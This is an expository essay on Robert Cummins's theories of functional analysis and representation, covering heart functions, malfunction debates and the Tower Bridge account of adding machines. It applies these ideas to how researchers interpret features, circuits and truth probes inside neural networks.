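# Robert Cummins's theory of representation and functional analysis, applied to reading the insides of neural networks

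## What Cummins set out to explain, and what it is to read a network

Robert Cummins (born 1944) is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science. Most of his work concerns two practices in psychology. Psychologists explain a mental ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities, and they say that states inside the head represent things outside it. Cummins wanted to know what kind of explanation the breakdown gives and what could make the claims about representation true. Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks now do both things with their networks, so his questions apply to their work too.

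### Cummins's main works

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists Robert Cummins with a 1970 doctorate from the University of Michigan and a post at the University of California, Davis. Four works mark the stages of his theory.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, began with organs such as the heart and kidneys. He argued that a biologist who states the function of the heart is explaining how the body circulates its blood, not why vertebrates have hearts, as Carl Hempel, Ernest Nagel and other earlier philosophers had assumed. She does this by functional analysis, which explains a capacity of the whole by simpler capacities and how they fit together. A capacity here is a disposition to do something under given conditions.

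In 1983 he applied the idea to psychology in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, which is about how psychologists explain abilities such as calculating or speaking a language. He argued that philosophers had misdescribed psychology because they still half-consciously held to an older model, in which explaining something means deriving it from a law.

Cummins (1989) took up the second habit in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, where he asked what makes an internal state of a computing system stand for anything. His answer, interpretational semantics, is that the state has content because an interpretation of the system's states shows that the system simulates some function. For example, we can read an adding machine's key presses and display as numbers and their sum.

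In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) developed a new account of representation, starting from error. He distinguished a representation's content from its target, which is what a system is using it to represent on a given occasion. Error is a mismatch between the two.

In a note on his PhilPeople page, Cummins writes that he abandoned interpretational semantics, his 1989 account of representation, shortly after publishing it, when he gave up symbolic computation as a workable theory of cognition. He kept functional analysis, which is one of the two themes running through the papers collected in *The world in the head* (Cummins 2010). His reason for dropping the 1989 account is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it to neural networks, because they are not symbol-manipulating programs of the kind he had in mind.

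### Representation, vehicle and content

In April 1775 Paul Revere's associates hung two lanterns in a Boston church steeple to warn people across the river that the British troops were coming by water. One lantern would have meant they were coming by land. The lanterns are a representation, which has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, here a pair of lights with a certain position and brightness. The content is what the vehicle represents, that the troops are coming by water. Vehicle and content can vary separately. Revere could have arranged for a bell to carry the same content, and on another night two lanterns in the same steeple might have lit the stairs and represented nothing.

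Cummins's lanterns have a whole proposition as their content, but they have no syntax. He uses them to show that something can have such a content without being built like a sentence, so one can look for contents in a brain or a machine without first finding a language there.

The lanterns have their content because Revere and the people watching the steeple agreed on a code. Biologists say that some cells in a frog's brain represent movement, though no such agreement gives those cells their content. Cummins separates two questions about representation. Empirical science can find out which states of a system represent things, and in what form. Explaining what it is for one thing to represent another is a problem in the philosophy of science, and he thinks that until someone solves it, theories of cognition that appeal to content rely on a notion that still needs explaining.

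Cummins could find only four proposals for explaining what makes a state represent what it does. The oldest is similarity, on which an idea of a red ball represents the ball by being like it. Another is covariance. We call a structure in the frog's visual system a motion detector because it fires when something moves in front of the frog, and on this view that regularity is all there is to its representing motion. The third, adaptational role, came about partly because covariance seems too easy to satisfy. A bee's dance tells other bees where flowers are, but its direction covaries just as well with other things, such as the absence of a cloud of insecticide there. The philosopher Ruth Millikan suggested that "flowers" is the right reading because such dances persisted as a result of bees following them and finding food. On the fourth proposal, functional role, a state has its content because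 of what it does among the system's other states.

A researcher who finds that a state inside a neural network is active whenever the input has a certain property is in the same position as the frog biologist. The state will nearly always covary with many other properties too.

### The computational theory of cognition

Cummins thought the question "What is mental representation?" was "hopelessly unconstrained" on its own, because common-sense psychology, neuroscience and computer modelling might each need a different notion of representation. He therefore picked one scientific framework, worked out what role representation plays in its explanations, and asked what representation would have to be for those explanations to succeed. He compared this to asking what space must be like if general relativity is true.

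He picked the computational theory of cognition as his framework. According to this theory, thinking is computing with representations, which are symbols. In long multiplication, for example, you find the product of two numbers by writing numerals in columns, carrying digits and adding. The numerals do not resemble numbers, but they are easy to manipulate, and rules that depend only on the shapes and positions of the marks give true answers about the numbers. Computational theorists hold that perceiving, parsing a sentence and planning a route work the same way. They think the brain holds symbolic data structures and transforms them by rules, and that the transformations make sense given what the structures stand for.

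Computers are proof that a physical object can do this. The theory lacks an account of why a given data structure stands for a number, or a cat, rather than for nothing. Cummins also refused to assume that the contents of representations are the contents of beliefs. A program that parses English sentences builds dozens of intermediate structures, and nobody is tempted to call them beliefs. The same caution applies to the internal states of a language model.

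In 1989 the main rival to this orthodox theory was connectionism, the tradition from which today's neural networks descend. Connectionists put representations in the activity of many simple units, or in the strengths of the connections between them. Cummins noted that the rules of an orthodox program operate on the items that have meaning, such as numerals that stand for numbers, while each step of a network's computation involves single units. When a network's representations are spread over many units, the thing that has a meaning, if anything does, is a pattern across hundreds of them, so reading the steps does not tell you where the meaningful items are.

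### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function turns every negative sum into zero and leaves the rest alone. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so its activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so its activation is 0. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the numbers in the final layer are the output. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the output is a score for every word or word-fragment that might come next. (Such models contain other operations too, but these are also plain arithmetic.)

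After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The network computes new activations for each input, so they are the natural place to look for a representation of that input.

Training sets the weights, which start as random values. Engineers run the network on an example and measure how far its output is from the right one, which for a language model is the text that actually came next. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody decides that a particular unit will stand for the past tense. By contrast, the author of a chess program may create a variable named CURRENT_POSITION, to borrow an example from Cummins, and the name records what the variable is for. A trained network's internal states have no such names, because no author chose what they should be for.

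One can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network, but these are several billion numbers, and by themselves they don't show how the network works the way the moving parts of an opened clock do. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could even write a whole language model as a single mathematical function, and the formula would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular case. They call it a fallacy to treat such a redescription ("it just multiplies matrices", "it just predicts the next word") as if it settled which capacities the model has.

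### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's computation from those numbers by reverse-engineering the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say the field's core working assumption is that a network's basic components are features. A feature is, roughly, something in the network's activations that corresponds to a condition in the world or the input, and that the network uses to do its task.

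Many units in image classifiers respond to several unrelated properties. Early work had suggested, too simply, that single units might each encode one visual property, such as red or a vertical edge. The hypothesis that replaced this is superposition, on which a feature is a direction in the space of activations, defined by fixed proportions of activity across the units. A layer of a thousand units has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore distinguish many more properties than it has units, with a little interference between them.

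People in the field also use "feature" for the property, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean a direction in the activations or the bridge itself. Williams and colleagues attribute the confusion to not distinguishing vehicle from content. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the pattern of activation and to call the property its content.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a sub-task. In an image network, for example, one feature might respond to wheels and another to car windows, and a later unit might have large positive weights from both and respond to cars. Those features, that unit and the weights between them would be a circuit for detecting cars.

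One way to test whether a pattern encodes wheels is probing. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input for the property of interest, and trains a small separate classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner have a good analogy for this gap. If you threw block letters into a pond, you might be able to work out from the ripples, with the right apparatus, which word they spelled, even though the pond does not represent the word.

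The alternative is to intervene by changing an activation while the network is running, leaving the rest alone, and seeing what happens to the output. This method relies on a standard view of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y.

Williams and colleagues review several studies that apply both methods to one question. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that the probes often detected things that merely correlated with truth in the training examples, and that they did not work reliably on new ones. They added that a state should not count as a belief unless it drives behaviour that suits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark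 later built better datasets and intervened. When they shifted activations along the direction their probes had found, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much stronger evidence that the direction matters to the model's answers, but it does not rule out the bee-dance worry that "true" is only one of several contents that would fit the results.

### Two questions about reading a network

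It is unclear whether reverse-engineering a network is functional analysis in Cummins's sense. The imaginary car circuit looks like a textbook case, with a capacity of the network explained by the simpler capacities of its parts and the way they connect. But Williams and colleagues, and Millière and Buckner, describe the field's aim as mechanistic explanation, which requires finding the actual parts and their causal interactions. It is not obvious that an analysis of capacities has to do that.

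The other question is whether these contents come from the network or from the researcher. Revere's code fixed what the lanterns meant, but in a network the researcher pairs a direction with "true" or "wheel". The content looks like the researcher's product if some other pairing would serve equally well, but it is a fact the researcher has discovered about the network if something in the network rules the other pairings out.

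Finding out what a model knows, including what it knows but does not report (the problem of eliciting latent knowledge), depends on someone's reading of its internal states. If such readings describe facts about the network, one researcher can show that another's reading is wrong. But if they depend on the reader, the claim "the model knows this is false" is partly about the person who makes it.

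## Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

In 1975, Cummins rejected two assumptions that he found in nearly everyone who had written about functions. The first was that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. The second was that a part's function is whichever of its effects help the system around it do something or stay in some condition. He developed his own account from his objections to these assumptions.

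### Why the heart is there

Hempel, who thought that explaining something means deducing it from laws and other known facts, saw the problem with the first assumption. You can't deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates, only that something circulates it, which could be an artificial pump. Adding the premise that blood circulates only in animals with hearts makes the deduction valid, but that premise is false now that surgeons can replace a heart with a pump.

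Nagel accepted a premise of this kind. For him, "the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to photosynthesise" means that plants need chlorophyll to photosynthesise. Cummins considered amending this view on Nagel's behalf to say that the part is necessary in normal circumstances, before any surgery. The amendment works for hearts but fails for kidneys. The function of your left kidney is to remove waste from your blood, but in normal circumstances your right kidney could do this alone. If scientists had at first known only about left kidneys, then on the amended view anything they said about the organ's function would have been false.

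The more serious trouble concerns causes. You can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. In the same way, Cummins argued, what a heart does can't be what caused it to be there. He allowed an exception for artefacts. A sundial's pointer is there because it casts a shadow on the dial, in the sense that whoever put it there wanted a shadow. But suppose the pointer is really a block that fell onto an old mosaic when a building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Its function is to show the time, but this doesn't explain how it got there.

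Cummins denied that natural selection explains why organisms have hearts in the way that a maker explains why there are sundials. One of his examples is the contractile vacuole, a structure that single-celled freshwater animals use to get rid of excess water. An individual has a vacuole because its genes specify one, and mutations change genes regardless of whether the result is useful. Selection then reduces the number of organisms with bad genes. On his view, selection explains why there are protozoans with vacuoles, but not why those protozoans have them.

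Cummins's argument that what a structure does can't explain why it is there is probably the weakest in his paper. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, accepts Cummins's main claim about what functional analysis is for, but points out that a useful structure helps its owners survive and pass on the genes for it. What earlier vacuoles did therefore partly explains why vacuoles exist now, though no single vacuole caused itself. Millikan makes much the same objection in *Biofunctions*. She adds that it doesn't harm Cummins's central purpose, because a mistake about how a system's parts got there doesn't affect his account of how the system works.

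McClamrock remarks in an aside that in learning or training, what a structure does might affect that structure itself and not only its successors. Neural networks look like a clear case, since a trained weight has its value partly because of how it affected earlier outputs. Stating the function of a part of a trained network could therefore explain how the network does something or why training left the part that way. Evidence for one explanation is not necessarily evidence for the other.

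### Which effects count

A heart circulates blood and makes noise, but only circulating blood is its function. On the second assumption, this is because circulation serves some condition of the whole animal that the noise doesn't. It is hard to say which condition, because every effect of a part contributes to something. The heart's beating, for example, also keeps the circulatory system from being quiet.

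Hempel answered that the condition is the animal's "proper working order". Cummins replied that being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions. To say what the vacuole's function is, we would first have to know the protozoan's function, and to know that, we would have to know the function of some larger system. This regress either never ends or stops at a function that nobody has explained.

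Defining a function as a contribution to keeping the organism "alive and healthy" avoids the circle but gives wrong answers. In some species of salmon, the functioning of the sex organs kills the fish. Adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that isn't its function. The best candidate for a definition is a contribution to the survival of the species, and Cummins granted that many biologists use "function" this way. But suppose pigeons had plenty of food and no serious predators, so that flying only wasted their energy. The function of their wings would still be to let them fly, and an anatomist could still explain how.

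McClamrock answers that flight helped the pigeon's ancestors, and that past contributions are what matter. He would count an effect as a part's function only if producing it in the past helped cause the part's present ability to produce it. This rule sorts the salmon and the adrenalin correctly, but it doesn't account for the anatomist, who can explain how pigeons fly without knowing anything about their ancestors. Cummins also objected that all such rules at best list the right effects, without explaining why anyone should call those effects functions.

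### Laws and analyses

Cummins holds that people speak of functions when they are explaining a disposition in a particular way. To say that sugar is soluble, for example, is to say that it would dissolve if you put it in water. Not everything would, so something about sugar must account for it.

One strategy is to bring the disposition under a general law, which Cummins calls subsumption. He borrows his example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, who used "elevancy" for the tendency of some objects to rise in water of their own accord. Suppose you hold a one-litre block of cork with a mass of 0.2 kilograms under water. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, about 9.8 newtons. The cork weighs about 2 newtons, so your hand must push down with the other 7.8 to keep it still. When you let go, the net force on the cork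 goes from zero to 7.8 newtons upwards and the cork rises. The law connecting changes in force with changes in motion holds for everything, not only for things that float, and the cork is special only in its low density.

The other strategy is to analyse the disposition into other dispositions, of the object or its components, whose organised exercise amounts to an exercise of the first one. (Cummins's word is "programmed", by which he means organised in a way that one could write down as a program or flow chart.) An assembly line can produce cars because each worker or machine on it can do one job, and doing those jobs in a certain order results in a car. A circuit diagram gives the same kind of analysis. Each symbol stands for any object with a certain electrical capacity, whatever its material, and the lines show how to connect these objects, so a reader can see how the device does what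 it does.

Cummins thought that biologists and psychologists mostly explain things by analysis. Physiologists divide an organism into systems with their own capacities, then explain these by the capacities of organs and smaller structures, continuing until the remaining capacities are simple enough for laws to explain. The behaviourist John Watson similarly tried to analyse a rat's ability to run a maze into a chain of conditioned responses, in which the stimulus for each response is the previous response or something the rat meets as a result of it. The analysis turned out to have limited value, but Cummins uses it to illustrate the type of explanation. If it is right, learning the maze is just a series of simple conditionings, and there is nothing further to explain.

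### The definition of a function

With analysis in place, Cummins could say what a function is. Take a system *s*, its capacity to ψ, and an analytical account *A* of how it is able to ψ. Relative to *A*, the function of a part *x* is to φ if and only if:

1. *x* is able to φ in *s*, and
2. *A* explains *s*'s capacity to ψ appropriately and adequately, and does so partly by citing the fact that *x* can φ.

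| Symbol | Heart | Assembly line |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, the part | the heart | the worker at one station |
| *s*, the containing system | the circulatory system | the whole line |
| φ, what the part does | pump | fit wheels |
| ψ, the capacity to explain | transport food, oxygen and waste | produce cars |
| *A*, the analytical account | the physiologist's explanation of circulation | the breakdown of production into jobs |

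A component has a function only relative to an analysis *A*. A worker who fits wheels can also sing and drive, but these abilities don't help explain how the line makes cars, so they aren't his function on it. If the line also makes bicycles, he may have a different function relative to the analysis of how it makes them. According to Cummins, "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because everyone has the same analysis in mind. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because nobody has used the noise to explain anything. If a psychologist found that the regular thump helped explain some mental disposition, the sentence would stop sounding odd.

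Sometimes the simpler capacities belong to the whole system and not to its parts. A person who can't cook can bake a cake by following a recipe, if each instruction calls for no special skill. The whole person, for example, stirs the mixture. Cummins adds a second clause for such cases, under which an activity of the whole system can have a function, as stirring has the function of keeping the mixture from sticking to the pan.

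The definition fits the imaginary car-detecting circuit. Relative to an analysis of how the network labels pictures of cars, the later unit's function is to combine evidence from the wheel and window features. Many real units respond to several unrelated properties, so the same unit could have a second function relative to another of the network's capacities, and neither would be *the* function of the unit.

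### When an analysis is worth having

You can describe almost anything as a set of parts whose activities add up to what the whole does. Cummins gave a deliberately silly example. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own continuous sound, and together these sounds form a "circulatory noise". The noise throbs because the heart beats, and it can throb at different speeds because the heart can beat at different rates. This is all presumably true, but Cummins didn't want it to justify the claim that the function of the heart is to produce a throbbing sound of variable tempo.

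Cummins replies that some analyses explain more than others. An analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated its final capacities are than the one it started from, the more they differ from it in type, and the more complex the organisation of the parts is. The third criterion goes with the first two, because simpler and more different capacities need more organisation to produce the sophisticated one. The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on all three. The heart's capacity to throb at different speeds is of the same type as the whole system's and hardly simpler, and the organisation amounts to several sounds happening at once. One could explain the noise equally well without the word "function".

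A computer does very well by the same measures. Its program explains how parts that store ones and zeros can together solve logic problems. Cummins says that the more the program explains, the less the physical facts about the parts matter. This is why a person and a machine might solve a problem in the same way, while nobody would expect the same explanation for how a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds.

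Cummins accepted that this is a matter of degree and that there is no line below which talk of functions becomes false. He called this philosophically disappointing and did not pursue it further.

Neural networks bring out another limitation of the measures. Suppose someone explains a language model's ability to translate by listing every multiplication and addition in order. These operations are far simpler than translating and very different from it, and their organisation is vast. By Cummins's three measures, the list should be one of the most interesting analyses ever produced, but it would be no more help than the single giant formula that Millière and Buckner imagine. Both lack intermediate capacities that a person can follow. Cummins came close to saying this in his later work, where he allowed that an explanation's success may depend as much on what the explainers know and can grasp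 as on its logical properties.

### Capacities and laws in psychology

That remark comes from Cummins (2000), *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, which returns to the theme of his 1983 book that psychologists don't explain things by subsuming them under laws. He attributed the belief that they do partly to psychologists' talk of "accounting for" data. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker's lips tend to hear the consonant the lips appear to be making. The effect is well confirmed, but citing it to explain why someone misheard a consonant only repeats the fact. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation didn't make the predictions any better.

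So the laws of psychology themselves need explaining. In 1975 Cummins accepted subsumption under a law as an explanation of why cork rises, and he allowed physiologists to stop analysing when they reached capacities that laws would explain. By 2000 he suspected that laws never explain in the sense philosophers had wanted, and he required an analysis to end in capacities that can be explained by how the system is built.

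Cummins argues that psychologists mostly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or making plans. He illustrates the difference between a capacity and an effect with two multiplying machines. One uses the method of partial products that children learn at school. The other multiplies by repeated addition, so it takes about twice as long to compute 24 times a number as 12 times the same number. Both machines have the capacity to multiply, but only the second shows this "linearity effect", which is a by-product of its method. Nobody would build a theory just to explain the effect, but it is good evidence about which method a machine is using when the answers are the same. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a machine using another method could calculate how long repeated addition would have taken and delay its answer to match.

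Different analyses can fit the same capacity exactly. Cummins cites a 1992 result by Paul Smolensky and two colleagues, who showed how to construct a neural network that produces the same parses as any given sentence-parsing program in a certain programming language. You couldn't tell from the output alone whether a system was the program or the network.

He also warns against confusing the analysis of a capacity with the analysis of a thing into components. In artefacts the two often match, because a machine with one part per job is easier to repair. They needn't match in a brain. Working out 27 × 32 on paper involves multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1, and as far as anyone knows, no component of you has either of those capacities. You do each step with your whole self, like the cook. All the same, a complete theory has to show how the system realises the capacities that the analysis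 ends with. Otherwise, Cummins says, there is no reason to think the analysis describes how this system does it. (How much this requirement leaves of the difference between functional analysis and the description of a mechanism is a matter of dispute.)

A programmer has to know how to compute square roots before writing a program that does. As Cummins notes, a neural network can instead be trained on enough examples with correct answers. Its makers still have to find the analysis afterward, as a psychologist does, though an artificial network is much easier to study than a living brain.

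### Too many functions, and broken parts

Critics have complained that the account assigns functions too freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives an example from Paul Griffiths, in which dirt gets stuck in a pipe and works as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to explain how the pipe controls the flow, so it seems to have a function by the definition. The three measures make this analysis uninteresting, since the dirt's capacity to block water is hardly simpler than the pipe's capacity to stop it, but they don't deny the dirt a function. Paul Davies proposed a stricter rule, on which functions exist only in hierarchically organised systems. It is not obvious that Cummins needs this rule, because an explanation of how the pipe works should mention the dirt, whatever we call its contribution.

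Millikan raises a harder problem about the analyst's freedom to choose which capacity to explain. A washing machine can clean clothes, but it can also warm the room and rattle the dishes. After choosing one of these capacities, the analyst must still decide which inputs are allowed and which surroundings are normal. The machine cleans clothes when it stands on a level floor at ordinary gravity with the right voltage, and perhaps also when it is switched off and the floor shakes in just the right way. Its physical makeup doesn't determine whether the second case belongs in the explanation. Two analysts who draw these limits differently may disagree about whether a change is damage to the system or an irrelevant event outside it. A researcher explaining how a network does something makes the same choices when she picks the inputs to test it on.

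The best-known objection is that the account doesn't allow for malfunction. By the first clause of the definition, a part has the function of pumping only if it can pump. A heart too diseased to pump therefore doesn't have that function, so it can't be failing at it. Karen Neander objected that biologists say such a heart has the function of pumping, and classify it as a heart partly for that reason. She and Millikan favour a theory on which a part's function is roughly what its ancestors did that caused them to be copied. Millikan calls this its proper function. A deaf ear still has the proper function of hearing, because hearing is what caused earlier ears to be copied.

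Cummins accepted the consequence. He allowed that people sometimes say a safety device has the function of preventing accidents even though it can't prevent any, but he took them to be talking about what its designer intended. Scientists analysing brains or societies have no designer to consult. Davies goes further, arguing that natural traits cannot malfunction at all. In his view, we expect a diseased heart to pump because it looks like hearts that do, and we mistake our disappointment for a fact about the heart. Ron Amundson and George Lauder answered Neander's point about classification by arguing that anatomists can identify a malformed heart as a heart by its structure and ancestry, without mentioning what it does.

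Millikan says that both notions of function are legitimate and useful, and complains that other writers keep setting her against Cummins. She illustrates the difference with the water cycle. The function of clouds in the cycle is to produce the rain that refills the lakes, but a cloud that produces no rain isn't defective.

*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (2023), a paper in *Philosophy of Science*, challenges the assumption, shared by both camps, that Cummins's definition rules out malfunction. The argument that it does treats "able to pump" as a single capacity, but there is a separate capacity for each set of conditions. A failing heart can't pump efficiently in ordinary conditions, but it may be able to with medication or surgery. If these were the same capacity, every curable heart would be both able and unable to pump efficiently, and the idea of a cure would be incoherent.

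The proposal distinguishes the conditions that trigger a disposition from those a thing must already meet to have it. The same condition can play either role. An engineer may say that a rocket with an empty tank can launch, since someone only has to fill it and press the button. Someone trying to keep a villain from the button may say that the same rocket can't launch, because its tank is empty. Two capacities count as versions of each other if they have the same result and the same total set of conditions, however those are divided between the two kinds. A healthy heart is already strong enough for the blood pressure, but in a failing heart someone has to bring that condition about. A part is dysfunctional when it has the function but needs more triggering conditions to perform it than some standard version of the capacity does. The rest of the analysis is unchanged, so if the heart needs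 medication to pump efficiently, the circulatory system needs medication to transport oxygen efficiently.

This proposal removes the contradiction but doesn't supply the standard, which might come from statistics, evolutionary history or a designer's intentions. It is also very permissive unless one limits the list of conditions, since almost any lump of tissue could pump after enough rebuilding. It leaves those limits to whichever theory of function one starts with. *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) includes the standard from the start by treating functions as dispositions that selection has favoured and dysfunction as the lack of those dispositions.

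Different standards can give different verdicts on whether a unit in a trained network has malfunctioned. Suppose engineers wanted a unit that responds to cars, but every car in the training pictures had its wheels showing, and training produced a unit that responds to wheels. When the network then misses a car buried to its axles in snow, the unit has malfunctioned by the engineers' standard but has done its job by the standard of what training favoured. The 1975 definition supports neither verdict, only the conclusion that the network lacks the capacity to recognise cars in snow.

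## How an interpretation gives internal states their content

A functional analysis can explain how a machine turns some of its physical states into others. But adding, for example, operates on numbers, which are not physical states. *Interpretational Semantics*, the central chapter of Cummins's 1989 book, begins with this difficulty. The computational theory of cognition is meant to explain thinking the way we already explain calculating, so Cummins first asks what representation contributes to the explanation of an adding machine.

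### Satisfying one function and instantiating another

A function pairs each input, or argument, with one output, or value. Addition pairs 2 and 3 with 5. Because a number itself can't be fed into a machine, you press a key with a numeral on it instead.

The function that the machine deals with directly is therefore a different one, which Cummins calls *g*. The argument of *g* is a sequence of key presses (clear, first number, plus, second number, equals) and its value is a state of the display. A machine *satisfies* a function if the arguments and values are literally its own states, so an adding machine satisfies *g* but not addition. It *instantiates* addition, because we can interpret the arguments and values of *g* as those of addition. On this account, a device is an adding machine if it meets four conditions:

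1. We can interpret its key presses, or the internal states they cause, as numbers.
2. We can interpret its displays, or the internal states that cause them, as numbers.
3. Its key presses cause its displays in a regular way, so that it satisfies some function from one to the other.
4. If someone pressed keys that we interpret as *n* and *m*, a display that we interpret as *n* + *m* would normally follow.

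The fourth condition does the most to separate adding machines from other machines. Suppose a faulty machine always displays the second number you enter. It satisfies a function, and you can read its keys and display as numbers. But no reading of the display could make it the sum, because the machine shows the same thing for 2 + 3 as for 7 + 3. The words "if" and "would" in the condition mean that a working calculator is still an adding machine when nobody is using it, and "normally" means that it is still one when its battery is flat.

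### The Tower Bridge picture

Cummins compares a machine that adds to London's Tower Bridge, which has a roadway between two towers and a high walkway above it. The roadway is *g*, which maps key presses to a display. The walkway is addition, which maps a pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation, *I*, with one connecting the key presses to the numbers they stand for and the other connecting the display to the number it stands for.

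There are two routes from the key presses to the top of the far tower. You can let the machine run and then read the display, or you can read the key presses as numbers and add them yourself. The machine adds if the two routes always end at the same number. Cummins puts this as a formula, in which *x* is a sequence of key presses, *y* is a display and "iff" means "if and only if":

g(x) = y iff +(I(x)) = I(y)

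Suppose *x* is the key sequence clear, 2, plus, 3, equals. Then I(x) is the pair (2, 3), and +(I(x)) is 5. For the formula to hold, the machine must show the display that *I* maps to 5. If it shows "6" instead, the formula's left side is true of that display and its right side is false.

A "5" on a calculator's display means five to us whatever the machine does, but Cummins argues that its meaning in the machine could be quite different. Suppose someone crosses the wires so that the display shows a 7 wherever it should show a 5, and vice versa. You enter 2 + 3 and see "7", and you enter 28 + 29 and see "75". The formula fails on the usual reading, but it holds for every sum if *I* swaps the two digits back. In this machine, a displayed "7" stands for five. Cummins points out that we could call the display scrambled only if its states had a meaning in the machine that could differ from their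 usual one.

He also imagines the machine as an archaeological find. Old documents tell you that it adds, and you can make it go by turning a handle, but you don't know how to enter a number or read an answer. You would have to experiment until you found an interpretation that made the formula true. You would then know what its states represent, and Cummins thinks there would be nothing more to find out about this. For the machine's states to represent numbers just is for such an interpretation to exist. (He limited which interpretations count, and this turned out to be difficult.)

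### Steps and causes

The formula doesn't explain how the machine satisfies *g*. A mousetrap satisfies a function from being tripped to snapping shut, and planets satisfy the laws that describe their orbits, but neither computes anything. For Cummins, a system computes a function by executing a program that produces the right output for each input. A person following a recipe does this. The recipe, like any functional analysis, divides the job into steps the person can already do.

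Cummins argued that a machine can execute a program without anything inside it that reads the instructions and makes sure the steps happen in order. Each elementary step is a function that the machine simply satisfies, and if the value of one step is an argument of another, the first step causes the second.

For example, suppose a machine adds 27 and 15 column by column. One step maps the digits 7 and 5 onto a 2 to write down and a 1 to carry. Another maps 2, 1 and the carried 1 onto a 4. The second step needs the carried digit, so it happens once the first step has produced it. You could draw the program as a flow chart, with a box for each step and arrows for causes. The machine executes the program if the chart correctly describes the machine's causal structure, or one of its causal structures if it has several.

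An interpretation of a program has to cover these steps as well as the input and output, so the carried 1 needs an interpretation too. In this machine it stands for one ten, because the next step correctly uses it as an extra ten.

### Representation as simulation

Cummins calls this kind of representation s-representation, with "s" for simulation. A state s-represents something when the system simulates a function and the state has the same role in the simulation as that thing has in the function. He thought mathematical scientists had relied on s-representation since Galileo.

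Galileo showed that a body accelerating evenly from rest to a velocity *v* over a time *t* covers the same distance as a body moving at a steady *v*/2 for the same time. Cummins goes through the proof earlier in *Meaning and Mental Representation*. It uses a right-angled triangle whose height stands for *t* and whose base stands for *v*, and a rectangle of the same height on half of that base. The triangle's area stands for the distance that the accelerating body travels, and the rectangle's area stands for the distance that the steady one travels. If *t* is 4 seconds and *v* is 10 metres per second, the triangle's area is ½ × 10 × 4 = 20 and the rectangle's is 5 × 4 = 20, so both bodies travel 20 metres. Proving the general result only requires showing that the two shapes always have the same area.

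The diagram represents motion without resembling it. Lines stand for times and velocities, areas stand for distances, and no line shows the path of either body. The diagram works because the laws of geometry constrain the lines and areas in the same way that the laws of motion constrain the times, velocities and distances. Doubling the triangle's height while keeping its base the same doubles its area, just as a body that takes twice as long to reach the same velocity travels twice as far. The Tower Bridge picture fits this case too, with the motions of the bodies as the upper span and the geometry as the lower one.

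Galileo meant the areas to stand for distances, but Cummins insists that his intention isn't what made him succeed. Nobody thinks that a linear equation represents how far a stone has fallen just because someone intended it to. A stone falls about 4.9 metres in one second and 44.1 in three, so a linear equation that gives the right distance at three seconds gives 14.7 metres at one second, three times the true distance. An equation of the same form models very well how long a machine takes to multiply by repeated addition. An equation can fit one system better than another, but Cummins thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which one it "really" represents.

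### Misrepresentation by degrees

Cummins thought that what a state s-represents depends on the processes that use it. He therefore rejected, for s-representation, the usual assumption that a symbol has to stand for something before anyone can use it to get something wrong. That assumption fits conversation, where you first pick out a person and then say something true or false about her.

Cummins's example is a bridge-playing program containing a data structure that the programmer has labelled "K-clubs", meaning the king of clubs. If the program is a complete failure at bridge, nothing it does with the structure corresponds to what happens to that card in the game, and the structure doesn't represent the card in the program. She should say that she meant it to represent the king of clubs and that it didn't work. If the fault is a bug in another part of the program, she can make the structure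 represent the card by fixing that bug, without changing the structure itself.

For Cummins, representation comes in degrees, as simulation does, and most programs that fail do so only partly. We call a failure misrepresentation when it isn't too bad, especially if we can identify the lapses and correct or avoid them, and we say that the system doesn't represent the thing at all when the failure is bad enough. Galileo's geometry can't follow the real behaviour of bodies perfectly, so one could say that he failed to represent it, or that he misrepresented it less badly than earlier theorists such as Jean Buridan. Cummins sees no real disagreement between these descriptions. Insisting on first settling whether Galileo represented motion at all assumes that representation is all or nothing.

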